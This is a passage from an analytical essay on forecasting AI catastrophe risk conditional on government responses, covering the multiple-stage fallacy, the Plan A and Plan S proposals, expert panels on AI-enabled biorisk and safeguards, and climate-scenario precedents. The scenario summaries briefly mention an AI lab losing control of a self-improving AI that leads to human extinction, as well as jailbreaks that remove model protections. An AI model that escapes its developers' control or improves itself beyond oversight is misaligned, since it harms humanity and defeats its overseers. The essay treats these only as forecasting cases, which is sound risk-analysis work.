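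Yudkowsky thinks people make this error because they are reluctant to give any step a probability close to 100%, forget other routes to the same result, and don't fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened. For example, a candidate who has survived four stages that were expected to eliminate him is stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance of surviving the fifth should be much higher.

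The same objection applies to *AI Survival Stories*, because it also multiplies the probabilities of the steps to a catastrophe. If the moderate optimist split each of the four layers in two and again gave each one a 50% chance of failing, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 6.25% to 0.4%, even though nothing about AI or governments had changed.

Multiplying the probabilities of the stages still gives the right answer if each one is conditional on the earlier steps and the list covers all the routes. Guessing the total directly can involve the same mistakes, but nobody can see them. Listing steps can also raise the estimate, as it does in the "default-failure" reasoning that Teshi described.

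Some readers reacted to Plan A this way. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who first thought that too many unlikely things had to go right. He then decided that this showed how hard the problem was, not that the plan was unrealistic. In reply to similar objections, the post argues that any future, including the real one, will contain some unlikely events. That is true of a detailed story, which will almost certainly not happen exactly as written, but a reader still needs to know which details the plan depends on. In the story, for example, China builds data centres in Canada. The deal could surely survive without that, but it needs a way for each side to check the other's chips.

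A forecaster can check a risk estimate by calculating it twice, once by multiplying the probabilities of the steps to catastrophe and once by multiplying those of the steps to survival. If the two answers differ a great deal, at least one of the conditional probabilities is wrong.

### If anyone builds it

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares avoid long chains in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that artificial superintelligence would cause human extinction if anyone built it with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like today's understanding of AI. The title leaves open whether anyone will build such a system, though people often read it as a prediction that everyone will die.

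Suppose a reader accepts the book's argument and puts the chance of extinction at 98% if somebody builds superintelligence this way, and at zero if nobody does. If she thinks there is a 90% chance that somebody will, her overall probability of extinction is about 88%. If she expects governments to prevent it and puts the chance that somebody will at only 20%, her overall probability is about 20%, the same as that of many people who think the book is badly wrong. Almost all of her hope depends on political action, apart from the possibility that researchers find a much better technique first.

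Soares and Plan A differ on that possibility. Plan A proposes using the slowdown, and a great many AI systems about as capable as the best human experts, to make alignment a mature science. Thezvi reports that Soares calls the scenario the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but doubts it would work as written. Soares expects people working with AI on alignment to settle on wrong answers and then press ahead. He prefers Plan S, an indefinite halt to frontier AI development, and thinks it "has a shot". He also thinks an attempt at Plan A might turn up evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S.

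Plan A is sympathetic to a halt and accepts that one might be better than its own plan. Hamamoto explains why Plan A doesn't recommend a halt. In its view, even a well-run halt could plausibly collapse within about ten years, and researchers would have made less progress on safety in the meantime because they would have had only weaker AI systems to study. Plan A says the choice depends on how long an agreement between the United States and China would last and how hard alignment is. The first question is political and the second is technical, and someone could agree with Soares on either without agreeing on the other.

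Lifland's supplement gives no estimate of takeover risk under Plan S and includes the plan's probability in "other". This gap is unfortunate because people with the highest conditional risk estimates tend to want Plan S.

### Dates that assume nobody slows down

Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive can also contain a hidden political assumption. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 states its assumption. Everyone who wrote it thinks AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the forecaster who expected it soonest had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

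Someone could accept this forecast in full and still expect such AI much later because she expects a slowdown. How much later depends on the chance of a slowdown and on what counts as a substantial one. *AI 2040* gives a race at nearly full speed only a 25–50% chance, but some of its alternatives delay AI by as little as a month or two.

The new dates also make the older estimates of risk harder to use. Lifland's figures assume that governments or companies attempt each plan from early 2029, and in the scenario AI doesn't automate the work of programmers until 2030. If AI can replace the best researchers in 2027, a plan that starts in 2029 would be too late to prepare for it. The 28% for Plan A would then describe an opportunity that had passed, and governments would have to start sooner to get the same benefit.

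## Panels that asked about risk with and without safeguards

Lifland, Greenblatt and their co-authors judged plans they had helped write. Three larger panels have also estimated a risk with and without safeguards, but none did so for existential catastrophe.

### Epidemics and safeguards

Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that an epidemic caused by people would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, according to the institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025).

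The institute then described 13 abilities that AI might have by early 2026 and asked what the risk would be if AI had each one. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.5% if AI could do that. Some of the other abilities raised the estimate by about as much.

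For the questions about safeguards, the experts had to assume that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25%, up from a baseline of 0.3%. It fell to 0.4% if two sets of measures were in place, which would undo almost 90% of the increase. The first set would require companies to keep their most advanced models private, so that nobody could download a copy and remove its protections, and to guard against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to answer requests it should refuse). The second would require companies in major economies that sell custom-made DNA and similar molecules to check their customers and look for suspicious orders.

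This design avoids the main problem in the treaty example, where governments mostly signed when AI was very dangerous. The forecasters assume the same AI capability with and without the safeguards, so a government decision to adopt them is no longer a sign that AI has become more capable.

The adoption of safeguards could still be a sign of something else. Suppose that, once so many people have this ability, there is a 20% chance that a terrorist group is seriously trying to use it. Without safeguards, the annual risk is 5% if there is such a group and 0.3% if there isn't, which averages 1.24%. Safeguards would cut both figures by 80%, for an average of 0.25%. But governments adopt them in 60% of the futures with such a group and only 20% of the futures without one. A forecaster who learns that safeguards were adopted will therefore think such a group is more likely, and will put the risk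 at 0.46%. The experts' 0.4% could be a good evidential forecast and still understate how much the safeguards help. The phrase "conditional on" allows either reading, so respondents had to choose one for themselves.

The 1.25% is also conditional on the ability but not on any particular response, so it should include the effect of any safeguards the experts expected anyway and is not quite the risk without safeguards. If a forecaster with these numbers gave the full package a 30% chance of adoption, her estimate of the risk without it would be 1.6%, and the package would reduce the risk by 1.2 percentage points instead of 0.85.

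The institute's summary gives no probability that governments and companies would adopt the package, so we can't calculate the overall risk from it. If we treat 1.25% as the risk without safeguards, the overall risk at this level of ability is 1.17% with a 10% chance of adoption and 0.57% with an 80% chance. Neither chance is unreasonable, given the history of screening in the United States. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* describes how screening there remained largely voluntary for decades. The Biden administration then made some federal funding depend on buying from suppliers that screen, and a Trump administration executive order emphasised enforcement and wider coverage. The package also requires rules for AI companies and action by other major economies, so its chance of adoption must be lower than that of an American screening law alone.

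The superforecasters and experts gave similar answers about AI's abilities, and both groups expected safeguards to reduce the risk substantially. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, superforecasters generally gave lower estimates of biological risk than specialists did, as Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* The two studies used different specialists, so we can't be sure why the gap shrank. But the new questions covered a single year and stated what AI could do, which left the two groups fewer assumptions to disagree about. If superforecasters simply trusted society's defences more than experts do, we would expect them to have given lower risks here too.

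Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, separated the risk from the effect of further safeguards by labelling the estimates "pre-mitigation". The estimates cover epidemics started by a lone attacker or a very small group. Righetti put the annual chance at 0.15%, rising to 1.0% if AI could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning, and nobody added further safeguards. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%.

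Righetti's figures still include some response, because the model allows for the chance that existing defences stop the attacker, but readers know that the figures exclude new defences. The model also multiplies a series of stages, so anyone can estimate a safeguard's effect by changing the stage it acts on. For example, better screening would raise the share of attackers who are stopped. Changing only that number gives a causal estimate that doesn't depend on why governments introduced the screening.

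### When the condition came true

Most of the experts in the institute's study expected AI to reach the abilities in question between 2030 and 2040. By April 2025, two months after the survey closed, the non-profit SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 model could match the best team of virologists on the troubleshooting test. Anthropic has also reported rising scores for its model, Claude. TIME concluded that human-caused pandemics might now be five times as likely as a year earlier.

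That follows only if the experts had correctly predicted how they would react, and a later survey suggests that they may not have. Some time after August 2025, the institute questioned a new panel of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the panel's median estimate of the risk for 2028 was again 0.3%, not 1.5%, although the test result was months old. The event was also defined slightly more broadly, to include outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The panels had different members, and some of the new forecasters may not have known about the test or may have thought companies' safeguards had improved. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that people's conditional forecasts show what they will believe once the condition is met. The institute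 planned to question the original experts again, which would be a much better check.

In the original answers, the median expert gave a higher risk if AI matched virologists on a test (1.5%) than if it had enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza (1.25%), even though the second ability is surely more alarming. The experts may have reasoned that such a high score by early 2026 would mean AI was improving very fast and would be far more capable by 2028. They may also have found it hard to compare two unfamiliar futures.

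The new panel's main task was to predict the result of an experiment by Active Site, a non-profit that tests how much AI helps with biology. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. Active Site randomly assigned some to use only the internet and others to use AI models as well, including some with their biological safeguards removed. Of the people with AI, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The median forecaster had expected 27% with AI and 12% without. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate among the 65 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

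Superforecasters came closest, with median forecasts of 16% for AI and 8% without it, while the virologists expected 40% and 30%. Superforecasters had done worse than experts on the AI questions in the 2022 tournament because they expected too little progress. A general tendency to expect less from AI would explain both results, so the experiment is not strong evidence that superforecasters are better judges of the danger.

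The experiment used models from the summer of 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since then. If a repeat in 2026 found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the forecasters would raise their estimate of the annual risk to 0.7%. But their median forecast for the success rate with AI was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

The 0.4% is hard to apply to the present because it assumes that half of all non-experts can make influenza, whereas AI met a different condition, the virology test. The 1.5% and the 0.4% are answers to different questions, but TIME's article makes them look like estimates of the same risk before and after safeguards, by giving the 1.5% for the test and then reporting that safeguards could bring the risk "back down to 0.4%".

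### Policies with a probability of adoption

A workshop in spring 2023 did ask how likely policies were to be adopted. Metaculus, a forecasting site, ran it with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) describes a two-day event with about 20 participants, some experts on AI or AI policy and the others professional forecasters from Metaculus.

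The organisers began with four pictures of 2030:

- **The Pause Perdures:** society has decided that much more powerful AI is a bad idea, and laws and norms keep systems at about the level of GPT-5.
- **Gatekeeper:** a single, arguably superintelligent system belongs to an international organisation under shared global control, and an agreement prevents rivals.
- **Accelerando, Diminuendo:** competing companies build many powerful systems, people hand over more and more decisions, and by 2030 the human population is falling sharply.
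- **Crash on Takeoff:** a company secretly uses AI to improve AI, loses control of it, and humanity dies out.

Experts listed the developments most likely to lead to each future, and the organisers turned the most important ones into questions about policy. These are some of the median forecasts:

| Response | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|
| US limits on computing power for AI, by 2027 | 15% |
| Required reporting of large training runs, by 2026 | 15% |
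| Enforced updates that make chips track their own use, by 2028 | 7% |
| API restrictions, by 2027 | 7% |
| API restrictions and export controls on AI models, by 2027 | 5% |
| US–China treaty on transparency about large training runs, by 2030 | 16% |
| Joint commitment by three of the largest AI companies to hold back development or deployment, before 2027 | 50% |

An API is the channel through which other programs use an AI model. Programs such as Auto-GPT had just begun to call a language model repeatedly to pursue a goal, and participants worried that such a program might use the model to rewrite and improve itself. API restrictions would be meant to block this. Export controls would make it illegal for anyone in the United States to openly release a model above a certain level of ability.

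The participants put the chance of this kind of self-improvement at 90% without API restrictions and 67% with them. They put it at 60% with both policies and 90% with only one or neither. These were the measures they were most optimistic about. With a 7% chance of adoption, the restrictions lower the overall chance of self-improvement from 90% to 88.4%. Making their adoption certain would lower it by another 21 points if the restrictions cause the whole difference between the 90% and 67% estimates.

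Participants may have read the question evidentially, as asking how likely self-improvement is in futures that have API restrictions. The forecast chance of API restrictions is 7%, and five of those seven percentage points come from futures that also have export controls. If the chance of self-improvement is 60% in futures with both policies and 67% across all futures with API restrictions, it must be 84.5% in those with API restrictions alone. On this reading, most of the apparent benefit of API restrictions comes from the export controls that usually accompany them. Participants who read the question causally would instead have meant that API restrictions alone lower the chance to 67%. Aldred notes that only five or six people answered each question on average, so the medians don't show which reading participants had in mind.

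Self-improvement is also a different outcome from catastrophe. The median participant gave only a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030. If every such catastrophe required self-improvement of this kind, and participants had the same deadline in mind for both, imposing the API restrictions would lower the 2% to about 1.5%. For the hardware policies, the workshop looked at the number of leading companies, which is even further removed from catastrophe. Participants thought that limits on computing power would raise the chance of more than ten such companies in 2030 from 51% to 68%, because the leaders couldn't use larger computers to pull ahead. They expected the benefit of slower progress to outweigh any harm from a more crowded race, but the report doesn't estimate the resulting change in risk.

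The workshop's most useful estimates are of how a warning shot would affect politics. Participants expected a "moderate" AI catastrophe to triple the chance of limits on computing power by 2025, from 10% without one to 30% if one happened first. To count as moderate, a catastrophe only had to make a senior official from one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council express concern in public, and participants gave this an 80% chance by 2030.

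Aldred also summarises the forecasts as a low chance of "meaningful" American policy before 2027, defined as policy that reduces existential risk by more than a trivial amount. This definition combines whether a policy is adopted with whether it works. Someone who was sure that Congress would limit computing power, but thought the limit would not reduce the risk, would have to call meaningful policy unlikely.

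Events have tested one of the adoption forecasts, but the result is ambiguous. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that required companies to report very large training runs, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Whether this counts as required reporting "by 2026" depends on how the question was worded. As with Plan A, how long the policy lasts also matters.

The report pools the experts and the professional forecasters into one median, so it can't show whether the two groups disagreed about politics, danger or neither. They also worked in mixed teams, which would have made any difference between them harder to see.

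The organisers were not neutral about policy. The Future of Life Institute had just published the open letter asking companies to pause work on the most advanced AI for six months, and its policy staff helped Metaculus write the scenarios. Humanity strictly limits the most powerful AI in both of the futures that go well, while companies keep pushing ahead in both that go badly. No scenario shows AI advancing freely and turning out well, or governments restricting it and regretting it. Most of the policies in the published forecasts are also restrictions, and none is public funding for safety research. The organisers' views probably affected which policies the participants compared more than how they rated them, since the participants were pessimistic about nearly all of the restrictions being adopted. But "most optimistic" about API restrictions means only that they preferred these to the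 other listed options.

### Twenty-four risks under two scenarios

The largest of the three panels estimated danger both with and without mitigation. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts in late 2025. In a Delphi study, participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. The panel covered 24 risks over three rounds, and experts rated the severity only of risks in their own field.

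For each risk, panelists divided their probability among five levels of harm by 2030. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of financial loss, or comparable damage to society, such as the collapse of democracy. This threshold is far lower than existential catastrophe, and financial loss alone could meet it.

The experts answered under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no measures aimed at AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. These are the average chances of catastrophic harm for four of the risks:

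| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm under business as usual. With mitigations, only five reached 10%, though all 24 remained above 5%. These figures can't be added to get an overall risk, because one disaster could count under several headings, and the experts didn't estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe.

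Saeri and colleagues warn that the larger reductions may only reflect larger starting risks, which have further to fall. That can't be the whole explanation, because competition had the lowest starting risk of the four but fell by 58%, while concentration of power fell by 39%. The experts may think racing is easier to fix. The scenario may also partly assume the fix, since much of the racing would already have stopped if every company and government were making a serious effort to reduce the risks.

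The word "cost-effective" creates a similar difficulty. A measure is cost-effective only if it does enough good to justify its cost, so the scenario assumes the efforts work reasonably well. The researchers kept the description short because they worried details such as a share of national income would anchor people's answers. They acknowledge that experts may therefore have imagined different policies. One might have pictured voluntary testing and another a licensing system, so the fall from 21.5% to 12% doesn't measure the effect of either.

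This design is better than the biosecurity study's in one respect. The business-as-usual scenario specifies what governments and companies do and rules out new measures, so the first column comes close to a risk without a response. The design also presents the two scenarios as assumptions rather than news, which makes a causal reading more natural, although experts could still wonder what had persuaded everyone to act.

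The experts rated how responsible various groups were for dealing with each risk, but didn't estimate how likely either scenario was. They gave the highest ratings to governance bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI. These ratings combined a group's duty to act, its ability to act and its contribution to the harm, so a high rating for governments could mean that they could easily solve the problem or that they have a duty to try. Like Riley in the adversarial collaboration, Saeri and colleagues think competition discourages developers from doing enough voluntarily. That is a reason to assign a low probability to developers trying, even where they could succeed.

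### Which parts each panel measured

| | Risk without the response | Risk with the response | Chance of adoption | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity study | AI's ability stated, safeguards left open | Yes, for named safeguards | None in the published summary | Epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 |
| AI Pathways | Yes | Yes, for named policies | Yes | Mainly AI improving itself |
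| Delphi study | Yes | Yes, for an unspecified set of measures | No | Catastrophic harm by 2030, for each of 24 risks |

Only AI Pathways has an entry for every part of the formula, and its outcome is a step toward a possible catastrophe. We can't fill the gaps in one study with numbers from another. The 7% chance of API restrictions can't be used to estimate whether governments will require DNA screening, and the Delphi panel's mitigations are too vague to assign a probability of adoption.

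None of the three studies separates the chance that governments try from the chance that they succeed. The biosecurity study is the only one that reports on experts and superforecasters separately, and it found that the two groups gave similar estimates of the danger and of the value of safeguards. Its published results wouldn't reveal a disagreement about whether anyone will adopt those safeguards.

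Newer work has mostly varied assumptions about the technology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses several AI models to forecast catastrophic risks every week, and asks them how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. The forecaster still has to guess how governments would respond, as with the slow and rapid scenarios given to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel.

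## Asking forecasters for the parts separately

A policymaker who hears that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether anything she does would change that chance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), gives this as one reason governments have made so little use of forecasts, and recommends asking conditional questions instead. For AI catastrophe, a survey could do this by asking each forecaster for nine numbers.

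### A short questionnaire

Suppose the survey borrows a definition from the 2022 tournament, in which a catastrophe means that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, at some point before 2100. It then describes three possible states of the law on 31 December 2030:

- **Treaty:** the United States and China have a binding agreement in force that caps the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, and each side can inspect the other's data centres.
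- **Licensing:** there is no such treaty, but American companies need a licence to train systems above a stated size, and the licensing agency has the power to refuse.
- **Neither:** anything else, including the repeal of existing rules.

Exactly one of these will be true on the day. The forecaster answers four questions:

1. All things considered, what is the probability of catastrophe?
2. How likely is each state of the law? (The three answers must add up to 100%.)
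3. Suppose you learn on 1 January 2031 which state came about. What would your probability of catastrophe be in each case?
4. How likely is the treaty if both governments appoint negotiators with authority to conclude it and keep them at work for two years? How likely is the licensing law if the president and the leaders of both houses of Congress push for it through a full session?

The third question uses the evidential wording because the law of total probability requires it. A survey meant to estimate the treaty's effect as well has to add a causal version of the question, such as the imaginary lottery.

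The descriptions are long because a phrase like "strong regulation" would let two people give the same answer about different laws. But even a precise definition can be met by something that matters little. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a Metaculus forecast that gave a 96% chance of machines matching human intelligence before 2040. They agreed with the forecast, but only because the question defined intelligence as performance on graduate exams, which they thought too weak a test to matter for policy. Similarly, a licensing agency that never refused anyone would satisfy the definition above.

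Here are one imaginary forecaster's answers. Her headline probability is 15%.

| Law at the end of 2030 | Probability | Risk of catastrophe | Contribution to headline | Chance if seriously attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 10% | 5% | 0.5 points | 40% |
| Licensing | 30% | 15% | 4.5 points | 60% |
| Neither | 60% | 30% | 18 points | |

Her answers about the treaty imply a 25% chance that both governments try, because 10% divided by 40% is 25%. If she had put the chance of success when both try at 8%, she would have contradicted her overall forecast of 10%, because a treaty can't happen unless both try. The same division is only approximate for licensing, because a licensing law that exists alongside a treaty counts under "treaty".

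### When the parts don't add up

Organisers can check on the day of the survey whether a forecaster's parts match her headline forecast. In the example, the contributions add up to 23%, but her headline forecast is 15%.

The organisers shouldn't correct the numbers themselves, because each possible correction implies something different about what the forecaster believes. She may have been picturing a fairly well-regulated future when she said 15%, in which case 23% is closer to her real view. Her 30% for "neither" may have assumed that governments would do nothing for the rest of the century, although the question specifies the law only as of the end of 2030 and Congress could still act in 2032. If allowing for that lowers her 30% to 17%, the parts add up to 15.2%. Or she may be more hopeful about politics than she first said, though she would then have to cut the chance of "neither" from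 60% to about 25%.

People round their answers, so a small mismatch between a forecaster's headline figure and the total of the parts doesn't matter. A sensible rule might be to ask again when the two differ by more than about a quarter. The comparison should use ratios, because a sceptic whose headline figure is 0.1% and whose parts add up to 0.3% has given answers that differ by a factor of three, even though the gap is only 0.2 percentage points.

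The adversarial collaboration of 2023 asked for one number fewer, since the researchers calculated the risk without each event from the forecasters' other answers. This calculation reveals inconsistent answers only when the result is impossible. If a forecaster gives a headline risk of 20%, an event probability of 50% and a risk of 50% if the event happens, the implied risk if it doesn't happen is −10%. If she lowers the risk if the event happens to 35%, the implied risk without it is 5%, which looks plausible. But she may actually believe the risk without it is 15%, in which case her headline should be 25%, and the researchers would have to ask her to find out.

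The order of the questions could also matter, because a forecaster who has just given a headline forecast may adjust the parts to fit it. Organisers could ask half the forecasters for the headline first and the other half for the parts first, and keep everyone's original answers along with any revisions. If the parts-first group's totals were well above the other group's headline forecasts, that would suggest that people tend to assume a helpful political response without noticing.

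A forecaster can easily pass the check without thinking hard about the question. If she puts the risk at 15% under every state of the law, her answers will match a headline forecast of 15%.

### The precedent in climate science

Climate researchers have studied human choices separately from physical danger for decades. Energy modellers and economists write scenarios of future emissions, and climate modellers work out how much warming each one would cause without having to predict what governments will do.

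In 2001, researchers argued publicly about whether anyone should estimate how likely different emissions scenarios were. The year before, the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had published a new set of scenarios without probabilities. The IPCC team that wrote them said it had no view on which were likely or desirable, though it noted that individuals and interest groups did. Schneider (2001), in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, argued that we must assess how likely warming is before we can combat it. Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), who had helped write the scenarios, replied in the same journal two months later. In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, they wanted researchers to study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely.

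The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) sets out the two positions. Schneider's is that if experts don't assign probabilities, decision-makers will do it themselves, without the techniques experts have for controlling known biases. The other is that experts' probabilities may misrepresent the uncertainty, because people don't know, or can't agree, how societies, economies and the climate interact.

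Schneider's side got an example in July 2001, when climate modellers who needed a probability distribution for future warming treated all 35 scenarios as equally likely. This seemingly neutral choice gave more weight to storylines that happened to have more versions.

A worse misunderstanding followed over RCP8.5, a scenario published in 2011 in which global carbon dioxide emissions tripled and coal use rose fivefold by 2100. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) explain in *On the death of RCP8.5* that it represented roughly the 90th percentile of scenarios without new climate policy. Many people nevertheless presented it as "business as usual", partly because of poor communication between the modellers who developed the scenarios and the scientists who used them. Hausfather and Peters objected in *Nature* in 2020. One concern, Scientific American reported, was that the label made climate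 targets look less achievable than they were.

In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues published the scenarios for the next round of climate modelling in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They left out emissions as high as those in the RCP8.5 scenario, which they now consider implausible because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent trends. President Trump announced that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG!" Hausfather and colleagues reply that policy and technology have lowered expected warming, and that RCP8.5 was never likely.

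A 30% risk of AI catastrophe under "neither" could easily be misread in the same way. Newspapers might report it as what experts expect, and if governments then signed a treaty and no catastrophe followed, critics might call it a failed prediction. Publishing the adoption probability beside each conditional risk would make both mistakes harder to make. Schneider's argument is also stronger for AI than it was for climate, because the headline probabilities people already quote contain unstated guesses about what governments will do.

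Van Vuuren and colleagues still agree with Grubler and Nakicenovic. They give no probabilities, because calculating them requires subjective judgements that few of their peers share. They do, however, expect the highest and lowest scenarios to be less likely than those in between.

Other features of the climate method don't carry over. It works because politics affects warming through emissions, and a tonne of carbon dioxide causes about the same warming whatever law or recession lies behind it. The warming forecast for a given emissions path is therefore roughly the warming that following the path would cause. AI has no equivalent quantity. The computing power that companies use for training is probably the closest, but better methods let them build an equally powerful system with less of it, and the danger also depends on how carefully they work. Climate modellers can also test their models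 against past temperatures. Even so, for the single emissions path in the new medium scenario, estimates of warming by 2100 range from 2.1°C to 3.7°C, with a central estimate of 2.8°C. Nobody has a comparable model of what AI would do under a licensing law.

The climate scenarios also assume that global warming does no damage to the societies producing the emissions. Van Vuuren and colleagues accept that this assumption matters most for the highest scenario, where the damage would be greatest. The equivalent for AI would be a world that suffers one AI disaster after another until 2100 and never changes its laws. The more dangerous a forecaster thinks AI is, the harder such a world is to believe in. This is a good reason for the questionnaire to fix the law on a single date.

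### Choosing a baseline

Measuring what a treaty would achieve requires choosing a baseline. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 50% with no response at all, 30% under current law, 22% if current trends continue and 5% under a treaty. The treaty lowers the risk by 45, 25 or 17 percentage points, depending on the baseline. Climate researchers face the same choice. The world has avoided 1.7°C of expected warming relative to RCP8.5, but about 0.7°C relative to the average of the scenarios without new policy, a baseline that Hausfather and colleagues consider much easier to justify. They add that nobody can know the true figure, because it depends on how the world would otherwise have developed.

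Christiano's "no effort" condition turned out to be seriously ambiguous, even though "no response at all" sounds like the cleanest baseline. A world with no response is also so unlikely that it adds almost nothing to anyone's overall forecast.

"Current trends" is probably closest to what people mean by business as usual, but projecting a trend in regulation requires a political forecast. If one person thinks governments are slowly tightening the rules and another thinks they are losing interest, the two will give different baseline risks even if they agree about the technology.

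Current law on a stated date is the best of the three for judging a particular measure, because anyone can look it up. The survey should tell forecasters to assume that companies do whatever safety work they would do under that law, and should say whether the government keeps enforcing it. It also has to allow for repeal. Hausfather and colleagues point out that policies could become weaker or stronger than they are now, so the new climate scenarios include one in which governments roll back their policies and another that freezes them as of 2025. A longer version of the questionnaire could split "neither" in the same way.

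A forecast that assumes current law can change because the law has changed. In 2015, the research group Climate Action Tracker projected 3.6°C of warming under existing policies. In 2026 it projected 2.6°C, partly because new policies had entered the baseline. If an AI survey assumed current law in both 2026 and 2028, its risk estimate might likewise fall even though nobody had become less afraid of the technology. Organisers who repeat the survey should therefore ask about the old baseline as well as the new one.

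### Whether splitting improves the answers

Splitting a forecast shows where people disagree. The evidence that it also makes their answers more accurate is mixed.

In 1975, the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong and two colleagues randomly divided 151 people into two groups. One group estimated unfamiliar quantities directly, such as how many packs of Polaroid film Americans used in a year. The other estimated the components, such as the number of families and the share that owned a Polaroid camera, and the researchers multiplied them. The second group was more accurate, especially on problems people knew little about.

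Donald MacGregor and Armstrong tested the method again in 1994, with ten problems and 280 people. Splitting a problem into parts helped when the answer was a very large number that people were very uncertain about. On other problems it often made the estimates worse, because errors in the parts can multiply as well as cancel out. These experiments are weak evidence about AI in either direction, because a probability of catastrophe is uncertain but isn't a very large number, and because the researchers could look up the quantities they asked about.

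Splitting a question can also raise people's estimates. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported in 1994 that people gave an average estimate of 58% for the chance that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes. Others judged heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" separately, and their estimates added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, splitting raised the total from 32% to 53%. Specific descriptions seem to remind people of possibilities they overlook when given a general one.

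Forecasters who judge a treaty, a licensing law, a pause and a liability rule one by one will probably give a higher total chance of government action than if they answered a single question about it. This effect works in the opposite direction to Yudkowsky's multiple-stage objection, and it could distort a survey about politics and AI. If the survey lists five ways for governments to act but describes the danger in one phrase, the total may be more reassuring than it should be.

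The questionnaire makes the probabilities add up to 100%, which prevents the total from growing but doesn't remove the problem completely. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed in 2005 that people lean towards equal shares for whatever categories a form lists. Listing three states of the law would pull every answer towards a third, which could inflate the 10% for the treaty. To measure this, organisers could give some forecasters a version in which "neither" is split into two categories.

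More recent work suggests that correcting inconsistent answers may improve accuracy more than teaching people to structure their thinking. In 2018, David Mandel and colleagues tested intelligence analysts on a problem with known correct probabilities. Analysts who used a structured technique from their professional training were, if anything, slightly less accurate than those who used no particular technique. But when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged them across analysts, the error fell by 61%. That figure combines both steps, so it doesn't show how much the adjustment helped on its own.

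Daniel Paleka and colleagues found something similar for language models in 2024. The models whose forecasts contradicted each other least also tended to be the most accurate. This matters for questions about 2100, because organisers can measure consistency straight away, without waiting for the answers. Consistency is still only a rough guide to accuracy, because the forecaster who writes 15% in every box can be consistent without being accurate.

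### Scoring the parts

On 1 January 2031, anyone will be able to check which legal outcome occurred and score every forecaster's adoption probabilities. Questions about earlier dates and smaller measures would give results sooner. Estimates of the chance of success if governments try can be scored only if governments do try.

The conditional risks are much harder to score. At most one of the three will ever apply, because the conditions for the others won't have been met. That one may not be resolved until 2100, and a single outcome is very weak evidence about whether 5% or 15% was the better forecast.

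Narayanan and Kapoor also show why a good record on other questions can't establish who is right about very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that the second never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from zero to one, the first would need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of getting the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion to be 95% sure of getting the better Brier score. A forecaster could therefore overestimate tiny risks enormously throughout her career, and nobody could tell from her scores.

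Adoption probabilities mostly avoid this problem because they tend to fall in the middle of the range. Suppose 30 laws each have a 50% chance of passing, and one forecaster says 50% for each while another says 20%. If the laws are independent, the first forecaster has a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score. In practice the organisers would need more than 30 laws, because one election could decide half of them.

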